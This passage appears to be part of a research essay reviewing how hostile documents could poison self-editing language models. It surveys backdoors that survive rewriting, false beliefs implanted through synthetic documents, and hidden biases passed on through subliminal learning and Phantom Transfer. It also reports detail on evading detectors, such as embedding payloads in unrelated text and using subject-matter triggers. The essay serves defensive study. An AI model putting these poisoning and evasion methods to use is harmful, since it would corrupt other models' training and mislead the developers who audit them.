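| Before the attack | 2.7% | 27.2% | 20.3% | 2.1% |
| No defence | 57.2% | 70.9% | 76.2% | 72.0% |
| Paraphrasing | 57.5% | 58.0% | 58.8% | 73.3% |
| Closed-book rewriting | 54.1% | 64.4% | 71.5% | 49.2% |
| Open-book rewriting | 25.9% | 30.7% | 34.5% | 33.4% |

Paraphrasing failed completely on both Llama models and helped somewhat on the Qwen models. The safety instruction made a large difference on Llama 8B but little difference on the other three. Only open-book rewriting worked on every model. Halloran and Bhatt attribute its success to the harmless examples, which seems fair, since the closed-book prompt was otherwise very similar.

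Relative to where each model started, open-book rewriting protected Qwen 1.5B much better than Llama 8B. Qwen complied with 27.2% of the harmful requests before training and 30.7% after, so rewriting prevented about 92% of the damage. Llama went from 2.1% to 33.4%, so rewriting prevented only about 55%. Only 100 examples in the training set had been harmful before the rewrite.

False claims and slants have no trigger either, so this experiment is a better guide than the backdoor results to what such payloads might do in a self-editing model. It may still make rewriting look too effective, because a rewriter can recognise a request for help with a crime from the request itself but can't recognise a false date without knowing the right one. Some payloads are even harder to recognise. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a poisoning attack that worked even after another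 model had paraphrased every example.

### Poison that few prompts reach

According to the argument from narrow subjects, a model that has already learned from poisoned data will rarely pass the poison on, because few prompts elicit it. This argument doesn't depend on a rewriter.

Zi Liang and colleagues tested this in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on datasets with 2% of the examples poisoned. Then they gave it clean queries from other parts of the same datasets and counted how many of its answers contained the payload. A developer might use such answers to train the next model. Some payloads were plain statements, such as a wrong value for a mathematical constant, a hostile remark about a politician or praise for one technology company. Others were backdoors from the five families that Halloran and Bhatt later used.

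The backdoors mostly worked on the poisoned model itself, with success rates above 80% in 13 of 15 tests, but almost none of the poison reached the synthetic data. Liang and colleagues report that under 0.1% of the synthetic answers were infected. Their detailed results include higher rates, up to 0.45% for backdoors and 1.1% for the wrong constant, but all are below the 2% in the original training data.

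To find out why, they examined about 4.3 million queries from public datasets. Depending on the dataset and the payload, between 0.00% and 0.24% of the queries had anything to do with the poisoned subject. A rough formula, which is not theirs, shows what follows from this. Let q be the share of queries that touch the subject, a the chance that the model produces the payload when they do, and e the chance that it produces the payload when they don't. The share of infected answers is then

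q·a + (1 − q)·e

For an ordinary attack, e is close to zero. With q at 0.24%, the infected share can't rise much above 0.24% even if the model produces the payload every time the subject comes up. Adding more poison to the training data raises a, which is already high, but doesn't change q. The attacker doesn't choose the queries, so they have no obvious way to raise q.

Research on distillation, in which a student model trains on text from a teacher model, supports this explanation. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) cites earlier work in which standard backdoors largely failed to pass from teacher to student, because their triggers were too rare in the training text. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) shows that this protection can fail when the trigger is built from several common words. The student acquired the backdoor more strongly as more of the distillation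 examples contained at least one of those words.

A similar effect appears in coding agents that revise their own instructions and tools while their weights stay fixed. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) gave three such agents practice tasks that they could pass only by writing insecure code. One agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine, is instructed to look for general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks. In early trials it never turned the insecure habit into a reusable tool, and the attack succeeded only after Roesner and Kohno rewrote that instruction. The other two agents were vulnerable without such a change. Prompting a model to write general lessons in its self-edits might remove narrow poison in the same way, but it would also remove the details that SEAL is meant to learn.

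### Payloads that spread anyway

Liang and colleagues then designed an attack that works despite the shortage of relevant queries. They put the payload inside ordinary examples on unrelated subjects, instead of in separate poisoned examples as earlier attacks had. The model learned to include the payload in answers on almost any subject. In the formula above, this raises e and makes q nearly irrelevant.

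The share of poisoned examples was still 2%, but the share of infected answers was often between 50% and 80%, and it reached 88% for the recommendation of a technology company. The result depended heavily on where the payload was placed in an example, and with some placements fewer than 1% of answers contained the wrong constant. Embedding the payload also tended to weaken the original attack. One backdoor that had worked on 99.5% of triggered prompts worked on only 57% when embedded, although mixing embedded and ordinary poison restored its full strength. When the team trained five models in sequence, each on the previous one's output, ordinary poison lost most of its effect after the first model, while embedded poison stayed effective through all five.

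These infection rates probably overstate the harm, because an answer counts as infected if it contains the payload in any context. In one published example, the model gives the wrong value for the constant and then adds that the number is actually pi. Training on this sentence would expose a model to both the error and the correction.

The embedded payloads could also be hard to find. The team tried a detector that looks for sudden drops in the probability a language model assigns to the text. It caught 87% of payloads inserted at random points, but only 29% when the attackers chose the insertion point carefully and had a model write linking sentences around the payload. In both cases it wrongly flagged about 14% of clean examples.

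The resistance that Liang and colleagues first observed was therefore specific to the older attacks. Synthetic data offered no general protection against attackers who planned for it.

### Whether the protection extends to SEAL

In SEAL the hostile document is the prompt, so q is close to 1. This removes the main reason ordinary poison failed to spread, so the low infection rates are almost no reason to expect SEAL to filter a document while processing it.

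Hostile documents matter more if the operator keeps the updated weights. A model that has learned a false date for a ferry probably won't repeat it in later self-edits about tax law or bird migration. But it could repeat a payload that fits into any text, such as a habit of recommending a product.

The evidence on rewriting applies more directly, but the rewriter in Halloran and Bhatt's study had advantages that SEAL's writer lacks. It was separate from the model being trained, so it was unaffected by any changes earlier documents had made to that model. In the closed-book and open-book runs, it was also prompted to expect an attack, whereas SEAL's writer is prompted only for implications. For passages, Zweiger and colleagues used the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which lacks the later training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Nothing in this setup would lead the model to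 treat a hostile sentence differently from the sentences around it.

The loss of exact triggers probably carries over to self-editing, since it requires neither a separate rewriter nor a safety instruction. A list of implications should change a document's wording at least as much as a paraphrase does. But sampling five self-edits per passage weakens this protection. If a trigger survived in 6.7% of self-edits, as it did in GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases, it could appear in at least one of the five up to about 29% of the time. SEAL's released code also trains on the original passage, where the trigger is intact.

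An operator could bring SEAL closer to the defence that worked best. Zweiger and colleagues mention that a separate teacher model could write the self-edits for a student. The operator could give this teacher a safety instruction and trusted examples, and leave the original passage out of training. But the two methods need different kinds of text. Halloran and Bhatt told their rewriter to be terse and limited it to 256 tokens per example, while SEAL's accuracy improved as its self-edits became longer and more detailed. A writer that keeps only what is certainly safe may discard many of the facts the model was supposed to learn, and nobody appears to have measured how much this would reduce accuracy.

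## The view that rewriting makes false claims stick

SEAL's results suggest that rewriting could make false claims stick. Training on a passage alone taught the model almost nothing, but adding implications the model had written from it helped a good deal. Zweiger and colleagues also found that asking for a "long list" of implications raised accuracy from about a third to 49.3% without reinforcement learning. The inner update works the same way whether or not the text is true, so an attacker's false document could likewise teach the model very little until the model rewrote it.

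This is an extrapolation, because the passages in those experiments came from an encyclopedia. False claims could give different results, for example because they may contradict something the model has already learned.

### One false date, rewritten

Suppose that a page about the Hallin ferry, which really began running in 1921, contains this sentence: "An old deckhand insists that the ferry didn't start until 1931, whatever the museum's sign says." A careful reader has two reasons for doubt, since the source is one man's memory and a museum disagrees with him. A model might turn the sentence into these training lines, all of them invented here:

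| Form | Training line |
| --- | --- |
| Restatement | The Hallin ferry began running in 1931. |
| Inference | Nobody crossed at Hallin by ferry in the 1920s. |
| Inference using outside knowledge | The Hallin ferry opened during the Great Depression. |
| Question and answer | When did the Hallin ferry start? In 1931. |

The deckhand, the museum and the grumbling tone are gone. The third line combines the false date with a true fact that the model supplied. It doesn't contain "1931", so an operator who later learned of the error and searched the training data for that date would miss this line.

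Models do write lines like this. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) introduced the list of implications that SEAL later adopted. They gave Llama-2-7B the false claim that Chauncey Billups, a basketball player, is associated with pesäpallo, a Finnish relative of baseball. The model had learned that the sport is popular in Finland, and it wrote that Billups was born there.

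They also trained a model on deliberately false facts and asked it questions that it could answer only by combining a false fact with other knowledge. With ten facts at a time, training on the bare facts gave 0.7% accuracy, training on their implications gave 20.0%, and training on implications that drew on related background facts gave 41.7%. With 1,000 facts, the figures were 4.1%, 8.1% and 12.3%. The ten-fact runs had only 30 questions each, so those numbers are noisy, but the three methods ranked in the same order for every number of facts they tried. These results support the argument better than SEAL's own, because the claims were false.

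It's less clear which form of rewriting teaches the most. *New News* (2025) reports that question-and-answer pairs worked much better than paraphrases or implications when Qwen2.5 models wrote their own training data about new information. But in SEAL, the question-and-answer prompt had the lowest starting score of the five prompts, 37.3%.

### Forty thousand documents about one falsehood

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of whether models come to believe false training text. It used synthetic document fine-tuning, which implants a belief by training a model on many generated documents that assume the belief is true.

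They began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the false fact holds. A language model then listed types of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, generated ideas for specific documents of each type, wrote them, and revised them after a round of criticism. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, for roughly $80 per fact. The team then trained an adapter for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages, which were added to keep the model from bringing up the fact in unrelated answers.

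They implanted 24 false facts this way, one at a time. Some concerned events after the model's knowledge cutoff. Others were false versions of recent events in its training data, or subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The rest were egregiously false, such as a law of gravity that used an inverse cube instead of an inverse square.

To measure how deeply the model believed a fact, the team looked at three things:

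- Generality: whether the model used the fact in tasks that never mentioned it. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- Robustness: whether the belief survived a warning that the model had just been trained on something false, and four rounds of argument with another model.
- Internal representation: whether simple classifiers reading the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) treated the implanted statement as true.

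The less outrageous falsehoods held up on most of these tests. The trained models used them in indirectly related tasks and mostly defended them under challenge, and longer reasoning made almost no difference. Egregious falsehoods held up less well. The model that had learned the wrong law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In a stricter test on a smaller model, the team trained classifiers to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. The classifiers could not do this for any of the events after the knowledge cutoff, or for three of the five false versions of earlier events. The results for events after the cutoff are harder to interpret because the untrained model already found many of the false versions plausible.

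Slocum and colleagues found that belief usually appeared with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million training tokens. A SEAL self-edit is much smaller, a handful of lines that the model trains on ten times. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of the same description, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse at applying the fact elsewhere. A self-edit is closer to the paraphrases, so I would expect SEAL to learn a false date well enough to repeat it, but to use it less reliably in other reasoning. The results on multi-step questions from Akyürek and colleagues are a reason to be cautious about this prediction.

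The ablations, in which the team changed one feature of the documents at a time, bear more directly on rewriting. Making the documents more consistent with the false description and stating it more plainly both strengthened belief considerably. Making them more realistic mattered much less. Replacing invented experts and institutions with famous ones, or removing them altogether, made no clear difference. So the deckhand's disappearance from the ferry example may not change what the model learns, because the source of a claim seems to have little effect in training, though it would matter more to a person checking the self-edit. The plain, direct statement that replaces him is the kind of text that strengthened belief most.

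### Warnings and pretence

Slocum and colleagues then tried to stop the model from believing documents by telling it that they were false. One version put a short warning at the top of every document, and another listed which parts were wrong. They also trained the model on conversations between a user and an assistant instead of documents. Without a warning, conversations implanted beliefs as effectively as documents did, provided the loss covered both the user's words and the assistant's.

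| Addition to the training text | Format | Effect on belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short warning | Documents | Weaker for egregious facts, little or no change for the rest |
| Warning that lists the false parts | Documents | Weaker for egregious facts, little or no change for the rest |
| Warning in the question or the answer | Chat | Weaker for egregious facts, no change for the rest |
| Instruction to pretend the facts are true | Documents | Prevented for egregious facts, only weakened for the rest |
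| Instruction to pretend the facts are true | Chat | Prevented for every kind of fact |

The failure of the warnings is surprising because the model understood them. When the team asked it whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily recognised that they were false, but it still learned their content.

The instruction to pretend worked in chat, where it was in the system prompt during training but not during testing. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the weight changes affected a role-playing mode but not the model's ordinary, truthful mode. This explanation is a guess, and it may not apply to SEAL, whose base model was not trained as a truthful assistant.

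A self-editing model may therefore still learn a falsehood that it has noticed and labelled. SEAL makes this worse when it trains on a single passage, because it treats each line of the self-edit as a separate training document, which separates a warning on the first line from the false lines after it. When SEAL trains on many passages, it keeps each self-edit whole, so the warning at least stays attached.

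The experiments don't rule out that labels could work. A one-sentence warning is a small part of the text when it sits above 500 tokens of confident falsehood, but it could be a fifth of a five-line self-edit. The team also didn't test lines that contain their own correction, such as "The ferry began in 1921, although one deckhand says 1931." Training on that line teaches the right date, but a model can write such a line only if it knows the right date or finds it in the document.

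### Disbelieving a claim and then learning it

A model can treat a claim in its prompt as doubtful but no longer do so after training on it. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts in the prompt of Qwen3-8B and compared the results with those from 25 copies of the model, each trained on 10,000 documents about one false fact.

When the untrained model read one of 80 false facts in its prompt, it went along with the fact in 30% of its answers, but only 8% of its answers did so without naming the prompt as the source. The models trained on a fact stated it as their own knowledge and defended it better when a user objected.

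Sutradhar and Roger also examined the models' activations with a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate state into the words it points towards. Words such as "false" and "wrong" came up often when the untrained model processed text that relied on a false fact in its prompt. They came up far less when a trained model discussed the false fact it had learned, although the same model's activations still marked other false facts as false. For SEAL, this means that a sceptical reaction while writing the self-edit does not protect the model unless it changes the training text.

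Their main experiment raises a further concern about the outer loop. They trained a single model on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by a prompt that stated the fact, and then gave it new false facts in the same kind of prompt. On simple questions, the share of answers that accepted the new fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% to 86% with 10,000 training facts. In a separate test, training on only 40 facts with 100 documents each raised the share from 8% to 28%. SEAL's outer loop also trains a model to respond to a prompt containing a passage with text that treats the passage as true. It uses only 50 self-edits per round, and the passages are true, so any effect may be slight. But it could make the model slightly more likely to accept false claims when it writes self-edits, and nobody appears to have tested this.

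### What a sceptical writer does to the text

One reply is that a writer with contrary knowledge may leave a false claim out or replace it with the truth, rather than just label it. The false claim then never reaches the inner update by that route.

There is good evidence that some models do this. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, asked 22 versions of language models to summarise pairs of documents that differed only in their central claim. One document agreed with what models believe and the other contradicted it. Every model reported the contradictory claim faithfully less often, by between 3.8 and 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, and faithfully summarised about two-thirds of the contradictory documents.

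Zahraei and colleagues treat this as a defect because a summary should report what its source says. In a self-editing model it could be a defence, depending on how the writer departs from the source. On health misinformation and other sensitive subjects, one version of Tulu 3 70B silently wrote the opposite of the claim in 46.9% of cases, so a self-editing model would train on the reversed claim. Claude refused in 46.6% of cases. Gemma 3 27B often reported the claim and added a separate disclaimer, which the experiments with warnings suggest would do little to protect a self-editing model.

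The model that writes SEAL's training data is unlikely to be so sceptical. The smallest gaps, of 6 points or less, were in models that had learned to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training, and the gap grew most when developers trained models on people's preferences between answers. SEAL's base model has had neither instruction training nor preference training. The outer loop would also discourage corrections, because the reference answers come from the passage.

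Another experiment found much less silent correction. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, had nine models turn short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. Some facts were true, and others had wrong names, places or dates swapped in. On a five-point scale of faithfulness to the input, sentences based on false facts scored only 0.05 lower than those based on true ones. In one of a few exceptions, Llama 4 Scout was given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain and wrote the correct year, 1620.

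The models' inability to tell which inputs were false explains only part of this result. When asked to sort the inputs into true, altered and fictional, the best model was right 54% of the time and the smallest ones did little better than chance. But the large models were almost as faithful to inputs they themselves classed as altered (4.92) as to those they classed as true (4.94). The task probably matters too. A model is less likely to intervene when putting a bare fact into a sentence than when summarising a medical falsehood, and SEAL's prompt for implications seems closer to the first task.

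An attacker can also make objections less likely. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that models challenge a false statement less when the user attributes it to a textbook rather than a friend. Claimed authority may therefore keep the writer from challenging a falsehood, even though it made little difference when Slocum and colleagues trained models on the text.

### Using the model's own judgement as a filter

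Deductive closure training turns this kind of scepticism into a procedure. Akyürek and colleagues start with a statement, the seed, and have the model write statements that follow from it and statements that contradict it. The model then estimates the probability that each one is true. The method considers every way of marking the statements true or false and discards the inconsistent ones: if the seed is true, its implications must be true and its contradictions false. If the seed is false, anything goes. From what remains, it picks the most probable combination,

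T* = argmax over consistent T of ∏ⱼ p(tⱼ | rⱼ)

where rⱼ is a statement and tⱼ is the label, true or false, that T gives it. The model then trains on the statements marked true.

Suppose the model gives a seed a probability of 0.1, its one implication 0.2 and its one contradiction 0.9. Accepting the seed scores 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002. Rejecting it scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648, so the method rejects the seed and trains on the contradiction. This is the right result when the seed is false and the model already gives it a low probability.

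Suppose the seed is the ferry's false date. The model's training data never mentioned the ferry, so the model gives all three statements a probability of 0.5. Accepting and rejecting the seed both score 0.125, so the method has no basis for choosing between them. If the page's confident wording raises the seed's probability to 0.6, the method accepts the false date.

The consistency check does help with familiar subjects. In a test of claims about well-known people and things, where the model generated its own seeds, accuracy was 71.7% with ordinary prompting, 77.5% with the method without the check, and 83.5% with the full method.

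However, when the aim is to teach the model something new, Akyürek and colleagues treat the seed as true instead of letting the model judge it. An update is supposed to override what the model believed before, so they discard any generated statement that conflicts with the seed. If a hostile document supplied a false seed, this version of the filter would keep the falsehood and discard true statements that contradict it. Akyürek and colleagues warn that the method could also train models to produce logically consistent false facts.

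An operator could leave the judgement on, but it would then reject true news that the model rates as improbable. It would also mostly catch egregious claims, which are the hardest to implant anyway. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability a model gave to a false fact before being trained on it was a good predictor of how well training implanted it. A plausible false claim about a recent event or an obscure ferry is therefore more likely both to pass the filter and to be implanted.

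## The view that rewriting passes on bias no reader can see

Some researchers worry that a model's bias can reach the training data through sentences that are accurate, harmless and about something else, so a check for false statements wouldn't catch it. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, raise this concern for systems in which models write their own training data. Their evidence comes from subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through training data that does not mention the trait.

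### Owls in number sequences

Alex Cloud and colleagues first described the effect in 2025. They told a model, the teacher, in a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) that it loved owls. The teacher then continued sequences of numbers, and the team discarded any answer that contained anything else. They fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining sequences, without the system prompt. According to Gisler and colleagues, students named the owl as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the model did before fine-tuning. Computer code and worked mathematics problems also carried traits. In another test, a teacher that had learned to behave badly in general passed this behaviour on through numbers, even after the team removed those with unpleasant associations.

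The effect usually requires the student to start from the same model as the teacher. When Cloud's team trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o, almost nothing transferred. An invented example shows why this might be. Suppose that, in one model, a weight change that makes "owl" more likely also raises the chance of writing 087 from 1.0% to 1.1%. A teacher with this change writes 087 slightly more often. Training a student with the same starting weights to match the teacher's numbers can produce the same change, which also makes "owl" more likely. In another model, "owl" and 087 have no such connection, so training has to match the numbers through some other weight change.

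Self-editing meets this condition by design, since the model trains on text it wrote itself.

Even with a shared model, the effect often doesn't appear. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that a prompted teacher produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models. A self-edit is also very different from a list of numbers, so experiments that use ordinary sentences are more relevant.

### Faithful paraphrases

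Gisler and colleagues used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both teacher and student. In the system prompt, they told the teacher that it loved a certain animal. They asked it to paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes magnify objects, while preserving their meaning and keeping its own views out.

A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the team discarded those that scored 0.95 or lower or contained words associated with the animal. A different model then rechecked a sample and rejected about 2% of those the scoring model had accepted. The team trained the student for ten passes on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases, which included several versions of each sentence.

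The team repeated the experiment for dolphins and eagles with sentences that insulted the teacher's favourite animal, including one that called dolphins "vicious bullies". The table shows how much more often these students chose that animal than did students trained on paraphrases from a teacher with no system prompt.

| Animal the teacher loved | Unrelated sentences | Insulting sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
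| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
| Owl | +3.6 points (not significant) | – |
| Elephant | +2.6 points | – |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | – |

Only two of the five preferences transferred strongly, but for those two the insults made almost no difference. A teacher that preferred dolphins might have softened the insults, so Gisler and colleagues looked for this. In a second check, they found softening or reversal in fewer than 0.5% of the accepted paraphrases, which seems too few to explain an 18-point shift. They inspected flagged paraphrases by hand but did not have people check the whole set for faithfulness, and they accept that slight differences in meaning may remain.

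When a neutral teacher paraphrased the insults to dolphins, the student chose dolphins 34.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% before training, a difference that chance could explain. So thousands of openly hostile sentences did not make the student choose dolphins less often, while a hidden preference made it choose them more often. Open slants may still be harmful in SEAL. The student in this experiment saw the original sentence and the instruction to paraphrase it in every prompt, and the loss covered only the paraphrase, so it was learning how to paraphrase. SEAL trains on the statements themselves, without an instruction to paraphrase, and the experiments on implanted beliefs show that models learn the content of such text.

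### One direction in the model's activations

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose an explanation for how sentences about microscopes can pass on a preference for dolphins. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers added to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction. Blank and colleagues argue that a system prompt such as "You love cats" acts largely like a steering vector, and that the student learns to add nearly the same vector to its own activations.

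They measured the teacher's vector by comparing activations with and without the trait in the system prompt, averaged over many unrelated requests x:

v_teacher = average of [h(trait prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

Here h stands for the activations at a chosen layer. The student's vector compares the same model before and after fine-tuning, with a neutral system prompt both times:

v_student = average of [h_after(neutral prompt, x) − h_before(neutral prompt, x)]

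As training progressed, the two vectors came to point in increasingly similar directions. Training on numbers from a neutral teacher produced almost no such alignment. The team then tested whether the vectors caused the effect:

- They removed v_teacher from the teacher's activations while it wrote, leaving the system prompt in place. Students trained on the result acquired almost none of the trait.
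- They added v_teacher to a model with no special system prompt. Students trained on its numbers acquired the trait.
- They added v_student to the untrained model, which then showed the trait without any fine-tuning.
- They undid the student's change along v_student, which removed more than half of the trait.

These tests used number sequences, mostly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The team also used a Llama model with a preference for tigers to paraphrase a public set of instructions and answers, and the same four kinds of test again pointed to a single vector. Results were similar when the teacher had acquired its preference through fine-tuning. A self-editing model could therefore pass on a bias from an earlier update as well as one from its current prompt.

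This explanation also accounts for why the student and teacher must share a model. Adding a vector for cats makes a model talk about cats, but it also has side effects specific to that model, such as slightly different choices of digits. A filter removes the talk of cats but leaves the side effects. A student can use them to recover the vector only if the vector has the same side effects in the student. Consistent with this, a vector from Qwen generally helped Qwen predict its own biased numbers, while the corresponding vector from OLMo, another open model, made Qwen's numbers harder for OLMo to predict.

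The explanation also helps predict which traits will pass. Blank and colleagues extracted vectors for 16 animals and added each to the model's activations. Four of the vectors had no effect on the model's stated preference, and students did not pick up those four preferences either. Subliminal learning is therefore unlikely to pass on a false date for a ferry, since a single vector probably can't encode it. A fondness for the ferry company, or a general habit of flattering people, is more plausible.

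Blank and colleagues don't claim that the vector is a complete explanation. In Qwen, adding the student's vector reproduced only part of the preference for cats, and subtracting it didn't fully remove the preference.

### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues aimed to make the effect work between different models and in realistic training data. In Phantom Transfer, the attack mentioned earlier that survives paraphrasing, the teacher answers prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 everyday instructions. The system prompt tells the teacher to write with positive sentiment towards a target (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom), and the user's prompt asks for short answers.

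The team then removed any answer that matched one of about 100 search patterns for the target. Another model, which was given the target and the method of attack, rated each remaining answer three times, and the team dropped the answer if any of the ratings indicated a trace of favour. The remaining answers looked like data for teaching a model to be brief. For example, one answer in the Catholicism set gives Madrid as the capital of Spain.

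After training, the student answered 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, country or leader. The attack worked for nearly every combination of two teachers, four students and four targets, and models trained on clean data almost never named the target. Training on data from a Gemma model gave GPT-4.1 the bias. In a later test on three more models, the strength of the bias varied widely. Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time but Catholicism only 12%, while Gemma 4 12B named Reagan 6% of the time and Catholicism 38%.

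Draganov and colleagues then tried 11 defences that remove or rewrite training examples. Even a model told exactly what to look for flagged no more than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same rate as such checks flagged clean ones. The failure was specific to this attack, since the simpler version of the same check caught every poisoned example in an older attack that used a strange trigger word.

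Paraphrasing was more effective. GPT-5.1-mini rewrote every answer before training. The table compares the attack success rate after paraphrasing with the rate for a control, where the team removed 10% of the examples at random.

| Target | GPT-4.1, control | GPT-4.1, paraphrased | GPT-4.1 Mini, control | GPT-4.1 Mini, paraphrased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catholicism | 64% | 44% | 66% | 32% |
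| Reagan | 80% | 60% | 78% | 24% |
| Stalin | 33% | 8% | 59% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 44% | 36% | 52% |

On GPT-4.1 Mini, paraphrasing cut the success rate by more than half for three of the four targets, with falls of 34 to 54 points. Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from their strongest defences, including paraphrasing, as "marginal", but their own figures don't support that description. The success rate for the fourth target rose from 36% to 52%, which could be chance because each figure is based on only about 50 answers. The three falls are much harder to explain by chance, although a second training run might give different numbers.

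Paraphrasing filtered the attack in most cases, by the definition used here, but did not stop it. A model that names Catholicism as its favourite religion a third of the time still has a bias that clean training would not have given it.

The paraphrasing test also resembles self-editing. The paraphrasing model had no system prompt telling it to love anything. It received text with a faint slant and restated it, much as SEAL's writer would restate a document that an attacker had slanted in this way. Some of the slant survived, at least when the model paraphrased tens of thousands of short answers.

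### A trigger made of subject matter

The team also built a backdoor version. Gemma paraphrased the Alpaca prompts under a system prompt that favoured Reagan and separately wrote answers under one that favoured Catholicism. The same filters removed open references to both. Half of the final 50,000 examples came from this process and half were clean.

Models trained on this mixture named Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan. Mentioning the United States raised the rate less, and mentioning robotics or jazz raised it even less. Because the trigger is a topic, an attacker doesn't need exact strings, which paraphrasing usually destroys. Using Catholicism as the trigger for admiration of Reagan worked much less well.

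The backdoor also survived the paraphrasing defence, but that defence rewrote only the answers and left the prompts, which contained the faint traces of Reagan, unchanged in the training data. A self-editing model would rewrite the whole document, so this result doesn't show that such a trigger would survive in SEAL.

Draganov and colleagues also audited the finished models. Petri, a tool in which one model questions another and a third reviews the conversation, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones. Direct questions worked better on models poisoned by the ordinary attack. When the team asked a model trained to favour Reagan about its favourite things, a judging model flagged a problem in 100% of evaluations, compared with 30% for an unpoisoned model. Direct questions worked much less well on the backdoored models, which seldom show their bias unless someone mentions the trigger.

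### Whether the bias is really invisible

The bias is better hidden in some experiments than in others. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, report that follow-up investigations of the Phantom Transfer data found subtle traces of the preference, which models and people could often identify by reading the data. Some traces are easy to understand once someone points them out. One answer in the United Kingdom set lists "bin liners" among things people forget to buy for a party, which the paraphrasing model changed to "trash bags". Another answer addresses a grieving friend as "love".

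Finding such traces without knowing the target is harder. In a comment on *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, an earlier blog post about the same attack, a reader describes showing Claude three of the datasets and telling it that they might be poisoned. Claude correctly identified the one that favoured Stalin, but misidentified the New York dataset as promoting made-up answers and the British one as suppressing skill at design tasks.

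These traces probably explain why Phantom Transfer works between models. Many models have learned that "bin liner" is a British term, whereas the side effects of a steering vector are specific to one model. Draganov and colleagues also tried steering the teacher instead of prompting it, and the attack was weaker in most settings even though the steered text praised the target openly. This result, which they call confusing, suggests that the two kinds of transfer depend on different things. A self-editing model could be exposed both to subtle wording that an attacker puts into the document and to its own reaction to the document as it writes.

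A third possibility is that bias enters through selection. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) scored 740,000 existing pairs of chosen and rejected answers by how much a prompt to be sycophantic increased a model's preference for the chosen one. Training on 25,000 high-scoring pairs made several models more sycophantic, although no biased model had written any of the text. A model writing a self-edit also selects which facts to include. If a page makes the Hallin ferry sound admirable, the self-edit might mention its steel hull and omit its delays, and each line would still be true. A reader would have to compare the self-edit with the document to notice the omission.

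Software can sometimes detect bias that people can't see. Hu and colleagues developed a method called SALVE, which searches for the system prompt that best explains a dataset. It first finds a prompt made of numbers instead of words that makes the data as probable as possible. It then has the model put this prompt into words and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. In tests on number sequences from teacher models that favoured a particular animal, 18 of the 20 prompts it recovered named the right animal. The method also worked on datasets that failed to change the student's behaviour, so training data that appears harmless when tested on one model can still contain the bias.

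An operator could run SALVE on a collection of self-edits before the inner update. But the tests used 10,000 examples, many more than one document would yield. And because a self-edit is openly about its document, the recovered prompt might only describe the subject of the page.

### Whether a document can take the place of a system prompt

In most of these experiments, a system prompt created the teacher's bias, whereas someone attacking a self-editing model controls only the document.

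Hu and colleagues provide the best theoretical reason to think that a document could have a similar effect. They point out that subliminal learning from a prompted teacher is a case of context distillation, which means training a model without some text to behave as it did with that text. Their formula carries over to SEAL if the document C takes the place of the system prompt. The average loss on self-edits is then

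L(θ) = H(p₀(· | C)) + KL(p₀(· | C) ‖ p_θ(·))

p₀(· | C) is the original model's distribution over self-edits when it can see the document, and p_θ(·) is the updated model's distribution when it can't. H measures how varied the self-edits are, and training does not change it. KL measures how far apart the two distributions are, and it is zero only when they match. The inner update therefore pushes the model towards writing as if the document were still in front of it.

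In this formula, C can be any text, whether an instruction or an encyclopedia entry. The formula assumes that the model learns from unlimited, unselected samples, while SEAL uses a few. It also doesn't show how a particular document affects the writer. The system prompt "You love dolphins" is about the model itself, but a page by a dolphin enthusiast is about someone else's feelings, which a model may describe accurately without its own preferences shifting. An operator could test this by measuring whether the page moves the model's activations in the same direction as the system prompt does.

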